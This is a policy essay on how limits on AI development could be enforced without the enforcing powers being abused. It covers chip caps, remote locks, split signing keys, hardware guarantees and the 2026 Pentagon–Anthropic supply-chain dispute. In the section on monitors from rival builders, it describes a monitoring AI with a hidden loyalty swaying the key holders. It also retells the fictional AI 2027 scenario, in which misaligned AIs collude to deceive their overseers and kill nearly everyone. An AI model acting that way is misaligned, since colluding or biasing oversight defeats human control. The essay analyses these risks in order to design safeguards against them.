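Once a finding against an AI project has survived its checks and appeals, someone has to stop the project, and the methods used may work just as well against people who have nothing to do with AI development. Some methods are far more dangerous than others. A cap on new chips is hard to use for anything except slowing AI, but an agency that could break into any guarded data center could use that ability for many other purposes.

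### What else each means could do

| Means | What else the holder could do with it | What restrains the holder |
|---|---|---|
| Capping or withholding new chips | Slow a company or country over years, or bargain over supplies | Existing chips keep working |
| Remote shutdown | Stop anything that runs on the chips, at once | Only chips with the lock respond |
| Cutting off cloud or model access | Shut out a newspaper, a party or a foreign ministry | Customers can change supplier |
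| Legal orders | Punish a company on any grounds the law allows | Courts and national borders |
| Cyberattack | Read, change or destroy almost anyone's data in secret | The target's defenses |
| Airstrike | Destroy any building | Everyone sees it, and it may start a war |

Suppose a treaty halves the growth in AI chips, so that a cloud company that planned to go from 100,000 chips to 200,000 in a year reaches only 150,000. An official could not use this cap to silence one of the company's customers before an election, because the customer's programs would keep running on the existing chips. The cap also gives the official no access to anyone's files. But it is this hard to abuse only if it treats all buyers alike, for example through an auction, because an office that chose who got the remaining chips could reward its friends.

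The US government has already used its control over chip sales to China as a bargaining tool and a source of income. In April 2025, it restricted sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with earlier export controls. Officials justified the restriction on national security grounds. In July, the government agreed to allow the sales again, and the commerce secretary connected this to a trade deal on rare-earth magnets. In August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from sales of such chips to China.

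Remote shutdown works much faster, and how much it would disrupt depends on what else uses the chips. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* lists CT scanners, air-traffic radar and television broadcasting among the systems that contain its processors. The company has a commercial interest in making kill switches sound alarming, and a lock fitted only to the largest data center chips would not stop a scanner. But hospitals and broadcasters also rent data center chips. A lock that only slowed the connections between chips would obstruct large training runs with little effect on most other work.

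Cutting off access to a model or cloud service affects only that supplier's customers, but whoever has this power can target individual customers or whole groups, as the US government did when it cut foreign nationals off from Anthropic's best models.

Cyberattack is the most general of the six. A hidden frontier project's computers would probably be among the best guarded in the world, so anyone who could reliably break into them could also break into most parliaments, banks and election offices. The intruder could read and alter files as well as stop machines, and the victims might never find out. Rival states that wanted to sabotage each other's AI projects would need the same ability. Whoever develops the tools for such attacks may also lose control of them. In 2017, hackers published a tool the NSA had developed to break into Windows computers. Within weeks, attackers whom the American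 and British governments identified as North Korean used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted about a third of National Health Service trusts in England.

A worldwide lock on chips, or a team of AI agents able to enter any network, would be a new capability. Airstrikes can hit almost as many targets, but nobody can carry out many of them without being noticed. The United States and China also already have air forces, so an AI agreement would give them a new reason to bomb without adding to their ability to do it.

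### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Legal orders can be as narrow or as broad as the law behind them. A 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic was about the phrase "all lawful uses." American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in fall 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to accept all such uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. It said that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible.

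According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days from February 24 to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other federal agency. Alternatively, he might treat the company as essential to national security and force it to comply under the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies.

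Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The formal designation followed on March 3 and was the first ever applied to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). The next morning, the under secretary who had written the case against Anthropic emailed its chief executive about a new draft of the contract and said he thought the two sides were "very close."

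Hegseth relied on two laws. The older one, from 2010, lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems because of the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert them. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled that Anthropic did not fit this definition. The Pentagon's risk assessment had assumed that the company could access its models after delivery, but undisputed evidence showed that it could not see them, change them or shut them down. The law also did not let Hegseth ban contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Lin found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for criticizing the government.

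The other law, from 2018, has a broader definition that covers manipulation by "any person." On September 25, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) upheld the designation under that law by two votes to one. The majority did not question Anthropic's good intentions but held that motive was irrelevant. Anthropic decides through training what each new version of Claude will refuse to do, and its restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law required deliberate subversion. She warned that on the majority's reading, the company that replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

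The second designation therefore still stands. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favored the government in three major cases since 2018.

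The Pentagon makes a serious argument that an army can't plan operations around software whose maker may decide which lawful missions it will support. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, says Lin gave this uncertainty too little weight. The uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, which Lin agreed it was free to do, but it doesn't explain why a company that sells trucks to the army should have to stop using Claude for its accounting.

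The Pentagon was not enforcing a limit on AI development and never tried to stop Anthropic from training models. Even so, Anthropic told the appeals court that the designation could lose it contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In April, the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, partly because it saw only a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company. Hegseth's three-day ultimatum would have been far more threatening if he had also controlled a lock on Anthropic's chips. A lock could have stopped the company's work before a judge had read its complaint, without the cooperation from thousands of officials and contractors that a boycott needs.

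A loosely worded law limiting AI development could be used in the same way. A clause that let officials stop "any person" whose computing might endanger national security would resemble the 2018 law. There would be much less room for dispute over what the clause covered if it let them stop only training runs above a measured size.

### China, Nvidia and chips that report their location

Suspicion of a hidden control can do damage even if the control doesn't exist. On July 31, 2025, soon after the US government had agreed to allow H20 sales again, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain what it called "backdoor safety risks" in the chip. Xinhua (2025) reported that the regulator asked for supporting evidence, and that it was suspicious because American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips and American AI experts had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's tracking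 and remote shutdown technologies were mature.

Neither reason shows that the H20 contained such functions, and the regulator published no evidence that it did. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia told the Associated Press its chips have no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them." Buyers can't easily check this, though, and the American proposals had in fact been made.

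The main proposal is the Chip Security Act, which Amodei supports and which is meant to stop smuggling. As drafted, it would allow the location check to be an inspection, a statement by the company or a signal from the chip itself. To check by signal, a server at a known place could send the chip a message and time the reply. Signals in optical cable travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away by cable. Delays on the line can only make the chip look farther away than it is.

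Such a check is narrow because it reveals roughly which country a chip is in and nothing about what it computes. It would become broad if the chip also switched itself off whenever a check failed, because whoever ran the server could then shut down any chip by ignoring its replies. The Chinese regulator's statement treated tracking and shutdown together, and a buyer has some reason to do the same, since a government that has secured tracking may later ask for the ability to shut chips down.

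The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether location checks would work. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). If Foster is right, Nvidia's denial about its existing chips will do less to reassure Chinese buyers about its future ones.

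In November, senators were considering adding the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the annual defense package. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on December 3, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach three export-control bills. The most important would bar Nvidia from selling its Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act is probably one of the other two, but this isn't confirmed.

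### Why a chokepoint is tempting

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman offer a general explanation for such conflicts in their 2019 article *Weaponized Interdependence*. They argue that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs because everyone wants to connect where others already have. A state with legal authority over a hub can collect information about what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and cut others off (the "chokepoint effect").

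Banks created SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative, to carry payment messages between the world's banks, but governments later used it for other ends. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury secretly obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under pressure from the United States and Europe over Iran's nuclear program. In 2018, it suspended Iranian banks again under American pressure, although European governments still supported the nuclear deal that Washington had left.

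Once a chokepoint exists, using it has little downside for the holder. It hurts the target immediately and puts no soldiers at risk, so in every new crisis a leader who doesn't use it seems to be passing up an easy option. The hubs Farrell and Newman wrote about mostly arose for commercial reasons, but a system for limiting AI would create one deliberately. A chip register would be the panopticon, used to monitor others, and a remote lock would be the chokepoint, used to cut them off.

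Targets of this kind of power respond by building substitutes. Russia began developing its own bank messaging system in 2014, when Western politicians were talking about cutting the country off from SWIFT, and China opened an international payment system in 2015. In 2025, the Associated Press reported that the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself, but the court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German product. Chinese officials summoned Nvidia and then discouraged companies from buying its H20 chip, which helped Chinese chipmakers.

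The Pentagon did much the same with Claude, fearing that a supplier might use its control over the model's training to limit military operations. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that by September 2026 the Pentagon was about to finish moving all its classified AI work to other models. It could do this within months because several American companies sell comparable models. Replacing Nvidia's chips and TSMC's factories would take a country many years, so whoever controlled those could exploit that control for longer before losing it.

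Substitution would also weaken the limit on AI development. If chips with a lock make up 90 percent of the world's AI compute, enforcers cannot control the other 10 percent. If distrustful countries then make enough of their own chips to reduce the locked share to 60 percent, the share outside the enforcers' control rises to 40 percent. An enforcer who cared mainly about AI risk would therefore use the lock only against real violations. But a government that misuses the lock benefits immediately, and the loss of control may not occur until a later government is in office.

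### Powers that stayed within their purpose

Some organizations that control a chokepoint have refused to use it for other ends. A few days after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the Ukrainian government asked ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet addresses, to revoke Russian domains such as .ru. ICANN refused, saying that its job was to keep the internet working and that it had no authority to impose sanctions. It also depends on the cooperation of network operators everywhere, who could set up a rival address system if they stopped trusting it. The US government had given up its supervisory contract with ICANN in 2016, although the organization is still subject to American law. SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international payments, had less choice. It disconnected several Russian banks that March because it had to obey the European Union.

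In other cases, the power was too narrow to be worth abusing. The Montreal Protocol restricts trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries outside the treaty. Nobody has used these restrictions to pressure countries over unrelated issues, largely because losing access to a particular refrigerant does a country little other harm. Access to AI chips matters far more, and the difference will grow as more of the economy runs on them.

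General rules are also harder to use against a single company. When the American aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, the order applied to every American airline that flew it. An official who wanted to hurt one airline would have had to hurt its competitors too, and engineers could check whether the aircraft had the defect. An AI rule that stopped every training run above a certain size would have some of this protection, though less if only one company could afford such runs.

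A government can also remove a power altogether. The United States used to deliberately make civilian GPS signals less accurate. It stopped in 2000, and in 2007 it decided to buy satellites that couldn't do this, which bound later presidents more firmly than a promise would have. It kept other ways of denying the signal in a war zone, and the European Union built its own satellite system, Galileo, anyway. Building chips without a remote lock would be a similar commitment, but enforcers would then have to rely on slower or more violent means. Dividing the keys among several parties might keep the lock available while making it harder for any one of them to misuse.

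It is hard to say how common such restraint is. Regulators that keep to their purpose attract less attention than those that abuse their power, so well-known cases probably overstate how often powers spread to new purposes. But some abuses stay secret for years, as the American use of SWIFT's records did until 2006. Most of the examples of restraint also involve powers that would have been little use against a rival state or a domestic opponent. The main exception is ICANN, which isn't a government.

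### Testing how far a power reaches

Governments could test whether most of these tools can be used for other ends before adopting them. They could build a test network with a training run, a hospital, a newspaper and a party headquarters on it, and give a team of officials one tool at a time. The officials would first try to stop the training run and then try to silence the newspaper. If a lock that slows connections between chips stopped nearly all the forbidden runs and never interfered with the newspaper, negotiators could be fairly confident in it. If the officials could use a tool to silence the newspaper in an hour, only rules and institutions could prevent its abuse.

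After adoption, a public record of every shutdown order could reveal misuse. Suppose that critics of the government own 5 percent of registered sites, but 12 of the first 60 orders are against them. An even-handed agency would issue about three such orders on average, and the chance of 12 or more by luck is about 1 in 28,000. Critics might break the rules more often, so auditors would also need violation rates from random inspections. The record would have to include threats as well as orders, since Hegseth meant his ultimatum to secure compliance without an order.

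American courts and legislators may soon decide how far existing powers reach. If the full appeals court rehears Anthropic's case and rejects the broad reading of the 2018 law, officials will find it harder to use a security power in a contract dispute. Congress could also restrict such use by statute. In July 2026, a draft of the next defense bill included a provision barring the Pentagon from designating a domestic company a supply chain risk because it declined contract terms.

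The behavior of an international system's most likely targets would be good evidence of whether it was being used for other ends. If China kept buying chips with location checks several years after they became compulsory, its government would presumably have concluded that the checks weren't being used for anything else. If it paid much more for worse chips to avoid the checks, it would have concluded the opposite, and the limit on AI development would be getting harder to enforce in the country it most needed to cover.

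## Whether control can be divided so that no single party can abuse it

A remote lock on AI chips is most dangerous if one official can operate it alone. If several parties must agree first, an official who wants to use it to silence a newspaper has to persuade or corrupt the others. The number of parties who must agree is called the quorum. A treaty that requires a larger quorum makes abuse harder, but it also makes a justified shutdown easier to block.

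### Splitting a key

Suppose data center chips accept a shutdown order only if it is digitally signed with a secret key. The key is a very long number, and anyone who knows it can stop the chips. In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split such a number among *n* holders so that any *k* of them can reconstruct it, while any smaller group learns nothing about it.

The simplest version needs two holders. Suppose the secret is 7. The designer draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 4x, and gives each holder a different point on it, starting with (1, 11), (2, 15) and (3, 19). Any two holders can draw the line through their points and see where it crosses the axis. One holder can't, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. To require three holders, the designer uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine,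 and more complicated curves require more. Real systems use numbers dozens of digits long and arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock, so that too few points reveal nothing about the secret.

If the holders rebuilt the key each time, whoever assembled it could keep a copy and act alone from then on. Newer schemes avoid this by having each holder use its own share to produce part of a signature on the order. A program then combines any *k* parts into a signature that the chips accept. For the smelter, an inspector would send the evidence and a draft order to all the holders, each would decide whether to sign, and the chips would stop once enough parts had arrived. Brzuska, Klooß and Woo (2025) describe the same principle for encryption, where parties can read a message only if at least a set number of them cooperate. They note that experts still define the security of such schemes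 in different ways, although the American standards agency NIST is already standardizing them.

### Five holders

Suppose five institutions hold shares. For each one, there is a 10 percent chance that somebody has captured it, through bribery, threats or hacking, so that it will sign an abusive order. There is a separate 10 percent chance that it will refuse to sign a legitimate order, perhaps because of a political quarrel or a broken machine. With a quorum of three, an abusive order goes through if at least three holders are captured, which has a probability of

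10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9 percent.

There are 10 ways to pick three holders out of five and 5 ways to pick four. A legitimate order fails if at least three holders refuse, so the chance of deadlock is also 0.9 percent.

| Quorum | Chance of abuse | Chance of deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
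| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

A quorum of three is the natural choice if abuse and deadlock are about equally bad. Four is better if abuse is more than nine times as bad as deadlock. Five would cause still more deadlocks, so it is better only if abuse is more than 729 times as bad. These comparisons assume that justified and abusive orders are equally common. Someone who expects real violations to be rare and power-hungry officials to be common should choose a higher quorum.

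Even experts can underestimate the risk of deadlock when control is divided. In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research, the main academic society for people who design cryptographic systems, held an online election in which three trustees each held part of the key needed to count the votes. All three parts were required so that no two trustees could cheat together. One trustee lost his part, and the association had to cancel the result, as reported in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025) on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog. Heise's *WTF* observed that the association had evidently worried more about collusion than about locking itself out. For the new election, the association required only two of the three parts, so two trustees could now collude.

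### When holders fail together

The table's figures hold only if the five holders fail independently. Suppose they all keep their shares in security devices from the same manufacturer, and there is a 5 percent chance that somebody has planted a backdoor in those devices. Each holder's risk of capture is still 10 percent, but half of it comes from a shared cause. With a quorum of three, the chance of abuse rises from 0.9 to about 5.1 percent. Raising the quorum to five lowers it only to 5.0 percent, because anyone using the backdoor gets all five signatures. The chance of deadlock with that quorum would still be 41 percent.

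Alliances have a similar effect. If three of the five holders are governments that always follow the same great power, that power alone decides whether a quorum of three is met. The chances of abuse and deadlock are then both 10 percent, the same as with a single holder. With a quorum of four, the bloc would need at least one outsider, which would cut the chance of abuse to 1.9 percent but raise the chance of deadlock to 10.9 percent.

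Holders can also lose their independence by relying on the same advice. If all five ask one monitoring AI whether the evidence against a site is convincing, and that AI has a hidden loyalty, it could persuade all five to sign without anyone bribing an official. Treaty negotiators would therefore need to consider where each holder gets its devices, money and analysis, as well as which country it belongs to.

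Rival governments are good candidates to share control because they rarely want to abuse it in the same way. For example, an American president who wanted to shut down a domestic critic's computers would be unlikely to get China's approval. But the same rivalry makes deadlock more likely, and sharing control this way doesn't protect anyone whom both governments want to stop.

### Chips that need permission to run

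Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, proposes a quorum for the whole AI industry in *d/acc* (2025). He prefers to make people liable for the harm their AI causes, but would turn to hardware if liability looked too weak. Industrial AI machines would contain a trusted chip that lets them keep running only if three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties, all sign once a week. If they stopped signing, the world would lose perhaps 90 to 99 percent of its AI compute. Buterin would use this for a pause of one or two years at a critical time.

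The signatures would not name any device, so authorizing one machine to keep running would authorize them all. Nobody could use the scheme to punish a single company or to exempt an army. This is a large advantage over the powers the Pentagon used against Anthropic. Buterin also expects the nuisance of going online every week to discourage governments from extending the scheme to home computers.

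But the three bodies cannot use the scheme against a single violator. To stop the smelter, they would have to stop every industrial AI machine on Earth, including those that hospitals rent. Exempting hospitals would bring back the discretion that Buterin wants to remove.

His quorum also works in the opposite direction from the one in the table. All three bodies must agree for the chips to run, so any one of them can stop the chips. If each has a 10 percent chance of being captured, there is a 27 percent chance that somebody can switch off the world's AI, or extract concessions by threatening to. Ordinary failures matter too. If each body misses one weekly signature in a thousand, the chance of at least one accidental worldwide stop in a year is

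1 − 0.999^156 ≈ 14 percent.

Accepting any two of the three signatures would reduce this to about 0.02 percent, but then one alarmed body could no longer call a pause alone. A less drastic fix would be to keep each signature valid for a month, but a pause would then take up to a month to start.

Buterin calls the scheme a stopgap, since a laptop may be able to do what a supercomputer could do about five years earlier. He would use the time to build defenses against hacking, engineered diseases and manipulation.

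### Flexible guarantees

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would be more selective. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof box with a small supervisor processor that monitors every instruction and data transfer. The supervisor could give outsiders proof of what the chip had done, or it could block forbidden work, such as training above a certain size without a safety check.

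Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a basic design in which a few major states or groups of states act as approvers, and the devices accept new rules only if every approver has signed them. This makes it hard to add a rule that serves one government's politics, but it also lets the approver least worried about AI decide how strict the rules can be.

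The alternative is a vote. If new rules need five votes out of seven, a state must control three votes to block them. If it controls fewer, the others could pass a rule that slows down the kind of chip it mostly uses. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect the major states to insist on a veto. They suggest that smaller states could share one approver's key.

Each set of rules would expire, perhaps after three months, so that nobody could keep using an older, looser version. Expiry would also let one approver lock everyone's chips by refusing to sign the next version. To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie would let a majority of approvers extend the current rules. But if that majority is small, it could publicly agree to stricter rules, secretly extend the old ones and run them in its own data centers. One possible fix, whose details still need research, is to keep each approver's key inside a device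 that numbers every signature and blocks any that conflicts with an earlier one.

They also propose a fallback that would work somewhat like a bill of rights. After the rules expired, the chips would still run small jobs and anything the approvers had already declared safe, such as an approved model answering questions. A state that refused to sign could then halt frontier research without stopping hospitals from using AI. However, this fallback would be very hard to build into early versions.

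Some versions would also require an operating license for each device. Under Aarne and Petrie's version, a license from any one of a group of major states would be enough, so a company would lose the use of its chips only if all of them refused. With five states and the earlier figures, the chance that captured governments could cut off an innocent company is 0.001 percent. But a guilty company would need only one friendly government, so the chance that a legitimate shutdown fails is 41 percent.

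The safest choice may be a flexHEG that can prove what it has done but can't block anything. Such a device gives governments almost no new power to coerce, and its owner knows what each check covers and can refuse an illegal one. Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on these devices would probably also be more stable, because if one side cheats, the other can respond immediately. If the chips enforced the rules instead, a side that found a way around its own locks could race ahead while the honest side was still held back. But if an agreement based only on proof collapsed, nothing in the chips would stop anyone from using them for dangerous work.

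All of this is some way off. According to *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026), enforcement mechanisms in particular are still mostly policy proposals that engineers could not yet build. The paper recommends chips that can be slowed by degrees, so that a mistaken order would do less harm than a complete shutdown would. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that designers should make tampering visible, as nuclear inspectors do with seals, rather than try to make it impossible. It also warns that critical mechanisms will take years to develop, while the concentration of chipmaking that makes them practical is already declining.

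### Monitors from rival builders

Neither the United States nor China would want to rely on a supervisor processor built by the other. Aarne and Petrie suggest using two processors built to the same specification, one designed and made by each bloc. All data would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A backdoor in one processor would then achieve little unless the other had a matching one. Countries outside both blocs could trust the device as long as they believed the blocs weren't colluding. A second processor might raise the cost of the security features from 5 percent to 10 percent of the chip's price.

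The rule that locks a chip when its two processors disagree could itself be used for coercion. An American designer could stop Chinese chips by making the American processor disagree on command. Disagreement would therefore need a milder response, such as an inspection. Because of the same risk, Aarne and Petrie reject having each bloc build the processors for its rival's chips, though they would consider it for the sealed boxes.

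The same choice arises with two monitoring AIs that flag suspicious jobs. Suppose each catches 95 percent of violations and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of permitted jobs, and their errors are unrelated. If inspectors act when either one raises a flag, they will catch 99.75 percent of violations but investigate about 1,000 of every 100,000 permitted jobs. If they act only when both do, they will catch about 90 percent of violations and investigate two or three of every 100,000 permitted jobs. If the monitors' errors instead had the correlation of 0.26 that Gorbett and colleagues measured between model families, those two or three would become about 130. Inspectors might sensibly ask questions after one flag and pause a job only after two. If one monitor secretly protected an ally, a flag from the other would then still lead to questions, though not to a pause.

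Rivals could also build a single system together, justifying each design choice to one another so that nobody could slip in a hidden weakness. *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes how this could fail. In 2029, after an enormous arms buildup, the United States and China agree to replace their superintelligent AIs with a shared successor called Consensus-1. The two countries' AIs design it together, supposedly to want both nations to flourish, and the Americans swap out their old system under international monitoring. But both AIs are already misaligned and have made a deal with each other, so Consensus-1 serves their goals and eventually kills nearly everyone.

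The story illustrates how requiring several parties to approve a decision can fail as a check, though it is not evidence that this would happen. Two hostile governments formally had to approve the design, but neither could understand it without its own AI, and those AIs had more in common with each other than with the people they advised. A joint project would be safer if human engineers could check the result with simple tools, which is a reason to keep the shared system small.

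### Separate offices

Governments can also divide control by task, with one body collecting evidence, another judging it, and a third carrying out the response. This prevents the judging body from manufacturing evidence and the enforcing body from choosing its own targets. Nuclear inspections work roughly like this. The IAEA's board judges a case, and the UN Security Council can then impose sanctions.

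Suppose each of three such bodies has a 10 percent chance of being captured. An abuser needs all three to punish an innocent company with a false case, and the chance of that is 0.1 percent. One captured body is enough to protect a guilty company, because it can overlook the evidence, acquit or fail to act, and the chance that at least one is captured is 27 percent. Separation is therefore much better at preventing persecution than favoritism. Adding a second, independent body to collect evidence would lower the chance that a guilty company could be protected to about 20 percent.

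The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues separates these tasks only partly. A council made up of the United States and China decides disputes, but it also funds the technical body and can appoint and dismiss its head. The council acts only by consensus, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions. Other countries may join a debate if invited, but they can't vote.

This arrangement protects the two powers from each other very well, but it would also let either one block a finding against itself unless the final text took away an accused member's vote.

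### Expiry dates, public records and different majorities

A sunset clause ends a power on a fixed date unless somebody renews it. Congress attached one to parts of the Patriot Act, then repeatedly extended those parts. But in 2015, after Edward Snowden had revealed that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, the approaching deadline helped force Congress to end that program. The section of law behind it lapsed in 2020. Sunset clauses seem to give critics regular opportunities to challenge a power, but critics can use them only if they know how the power is being used.

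Expiry dates can also help violators. In 2015, the UN Security Council created a joint team with the chemical weapons inspectorate, the OPCW, to establish who had used chemical weapons in Syria. In late 2017, as the team was blaming the Syrian government for a sarin attack, Russia vetoed renewing the team's mandate three times, and the team ceased to exist. The following June, members of the OPCW, where no country has a veto, voted 82 to 24 to let the organization assign blame itself. An AI treaty could therefore let the power to punish expire while monitoring continued until members voted to end it.

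Fixed terms for the key holders may matter even more, because capture can build up over time. Suppose each of five holders has an independent 2 percent chance each year of being permanently captured by an outsider. The chance that at least three are captured is less than 0.01 percent after one year but 4.6 percent after ten. If honest newcomers replaced all five holders every two years, the ten-year risk would be about 0.3 percent. In practice, the outsider would have an obvious reason to try to capture whoever chose the newcomers.

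Public records can prevent secret abuse. Buterin suggests that chips could require proof that the weekly signatures had appeared on a blockchain, where anyone can see them. Chips with an individual lock could also reject any shutdown order missing from a public log. Nobody could secretly shut down a newspaper's servers, and the log could show which site was stopped without revealing the evidence behind the order. A public log would do little against a government that abused the lock openly and controlled the courts and the press.

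A treaty could also require more signatures for more severe orders. Two of five holders might be enough to order a site to preserve its records, three to pause a training run for 14 days, and four to disable chips permanently. Using the earlier figures, the chance of abuse would fall from 8 percent for the mildest order to 0.05 percent for the harshest. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a way for different kinds of update to need approval from different parties, so the technology could support this arrangement.

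Aarne and Petrie consider another kind of rule, a ratchet under which limits can be loosened but never tightened, so that no later majority could tighten them for political reasons. This would suit a treaty that began with very strict limits after a disaster. It would suit most other treaties poorly, because better methods keep making small computers more capable, and enforcers could not tighten the limits in response.

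### Vetoes and withdrawal

The strongest objection to dividing control is that the most powerful states won't submit to it. Suppose three of five holders must agree to an order, and two of the five, the United States and China, each have a veto. The chance of abuse falls from 0.9 percent to about 0.3 percent, but the chance of deadlock rises to 19 percent. If the order targets the United States or China, deadlock is almost certain. The holders could stop the smelter if it stood in a small country without powerful allies, but probably not if it belonged to the Chinese or American government.

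A great power can also leave. Aarne and Petrie estimate when this would be tempting. Let *V* be the value of winning an AI race, compared with a value of 1 for keeping the agreement. Let *c* be the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and *w* the chance that the first state to break the agreement wins. Staying is better if

*V* × (1 − *c*) × *w* < 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as staying in the agreement and the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent, a state should stay unless it has at least a 74 percent chance of winning. Quick detection could plausibly keep the chance below that. If winning is worth twice as much as staying, the threshold drops to 56 percent, and a state with a modest lead might easily believe its chance was that high. The formula treats defeat by a rival as no better than catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie concede that this is unrealistic, and that states would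 be somewhat more tempted to leave if they thought they could survive defeat.

Shared keys can slow a state that wants to leave the agreement. It could not rewrite the rules on its existing chips by itself, so it would have to break their locks or make new chips, which would give the other states time to react. But *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) identifies adoption, more than engineering, as the main obstacle to governing AI through hardware, and asks why the leading AI nations would put such controls in their chips at all. One answer is that chipmakers would find a single international standard easier than several national ones, but that seems unlikely to persuade a government that expects to win the AI race.

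### Independent offices in a one-party state

Dividing control among separate offices only helps if they can disagree. In China, the regulator, the courts and many large companies answer to the Communist Party, so if three Chinese institutions each held a key, the Party might control all three. Local governments there have sometimes acted independently, but in ways that would not reassure a treaty partner. In the 2010s, officials in some heavily polluted provinces under-reported emissions and switched off air monitors to protect local industry, until Beijing sent its own inspection teams. Provincial officials might similarly hide violations of AI limits to protect a local AI company.

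China's civil nuclear industry is a more hopeful precedent. Its regulators are part of the state, but they are technically competent and work alongside international inspectors. A treaty could require similar outside inspection instead of regulatory independence, which China's political system doesn't provide. This would do more to show other countries that China was keeping to the limits than to protect Chinese citizens from the enforcers.

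Agencies' independence isn't guaranteed in democracies either. In February 2025, President Trump ordered regulators that Congress had set up as independent agencies to submit their major rules to the White House for review. It seems prudent for an international quorum to count each government as one key holder, however many of its agencies have keys.

### Agreement at everyone else's expense

A quorum cannot prevent an abuse that all its members want. If the United States and China agreed, they could use valid signatures to raise the training limit for their own companies, keep it low elsewhere and deny chips to any country that complained. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a milder version of this problem. It lets five countries keep nuclear weapons, and many of the other members complain that those five have not done enough to disarm.

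If there are three approvers and extending the rules takes a majority, two of them could threaten to let everyone's chips lock unless the third gives them what they want. Aarne and Petrie observe that some people might welcome this kind of pressure, for instance to make a leading country share the benefits of AI.

Giving smaller states a joint veto over new rules would help them, as long as they could agree among themselves and resist pressure from the great powers that trade with them. Buterin's all-or-nothing signatures offer a different protection, because members couldn't stop other countries' machines without stopping their own. A treaty could apply the same principle to ordinary limits by holding all members, including their armed forces, to the same thresholds. The great powers would dislike this most, but it would be a small burden if they intended to keep to the limits.

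### Rehearsals with real keys

Governments could cheaply test how independent a set of key holders is. They could give five institutions from different countries the keys to a test cluster and send them 200 fabricated shutdown orders over two years, hidden among genuine ones. Suppose each institution wrongly approved 10 percent of the fabricated orders. If their mistakes were unrelated, three or more institutions would approve the same fabricated order only about twice. If this happened ten times, the institutions would have some common weakness, which the organizers could look for by changing the institutions' software, their advisers or the way they received the evidence.

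A trial of paired processors would show whether honest devices agree often enough to be useful. If each pair disagreed by accident once in ten years, a site with 40,000 chips would have about 11 lockdowns a day.

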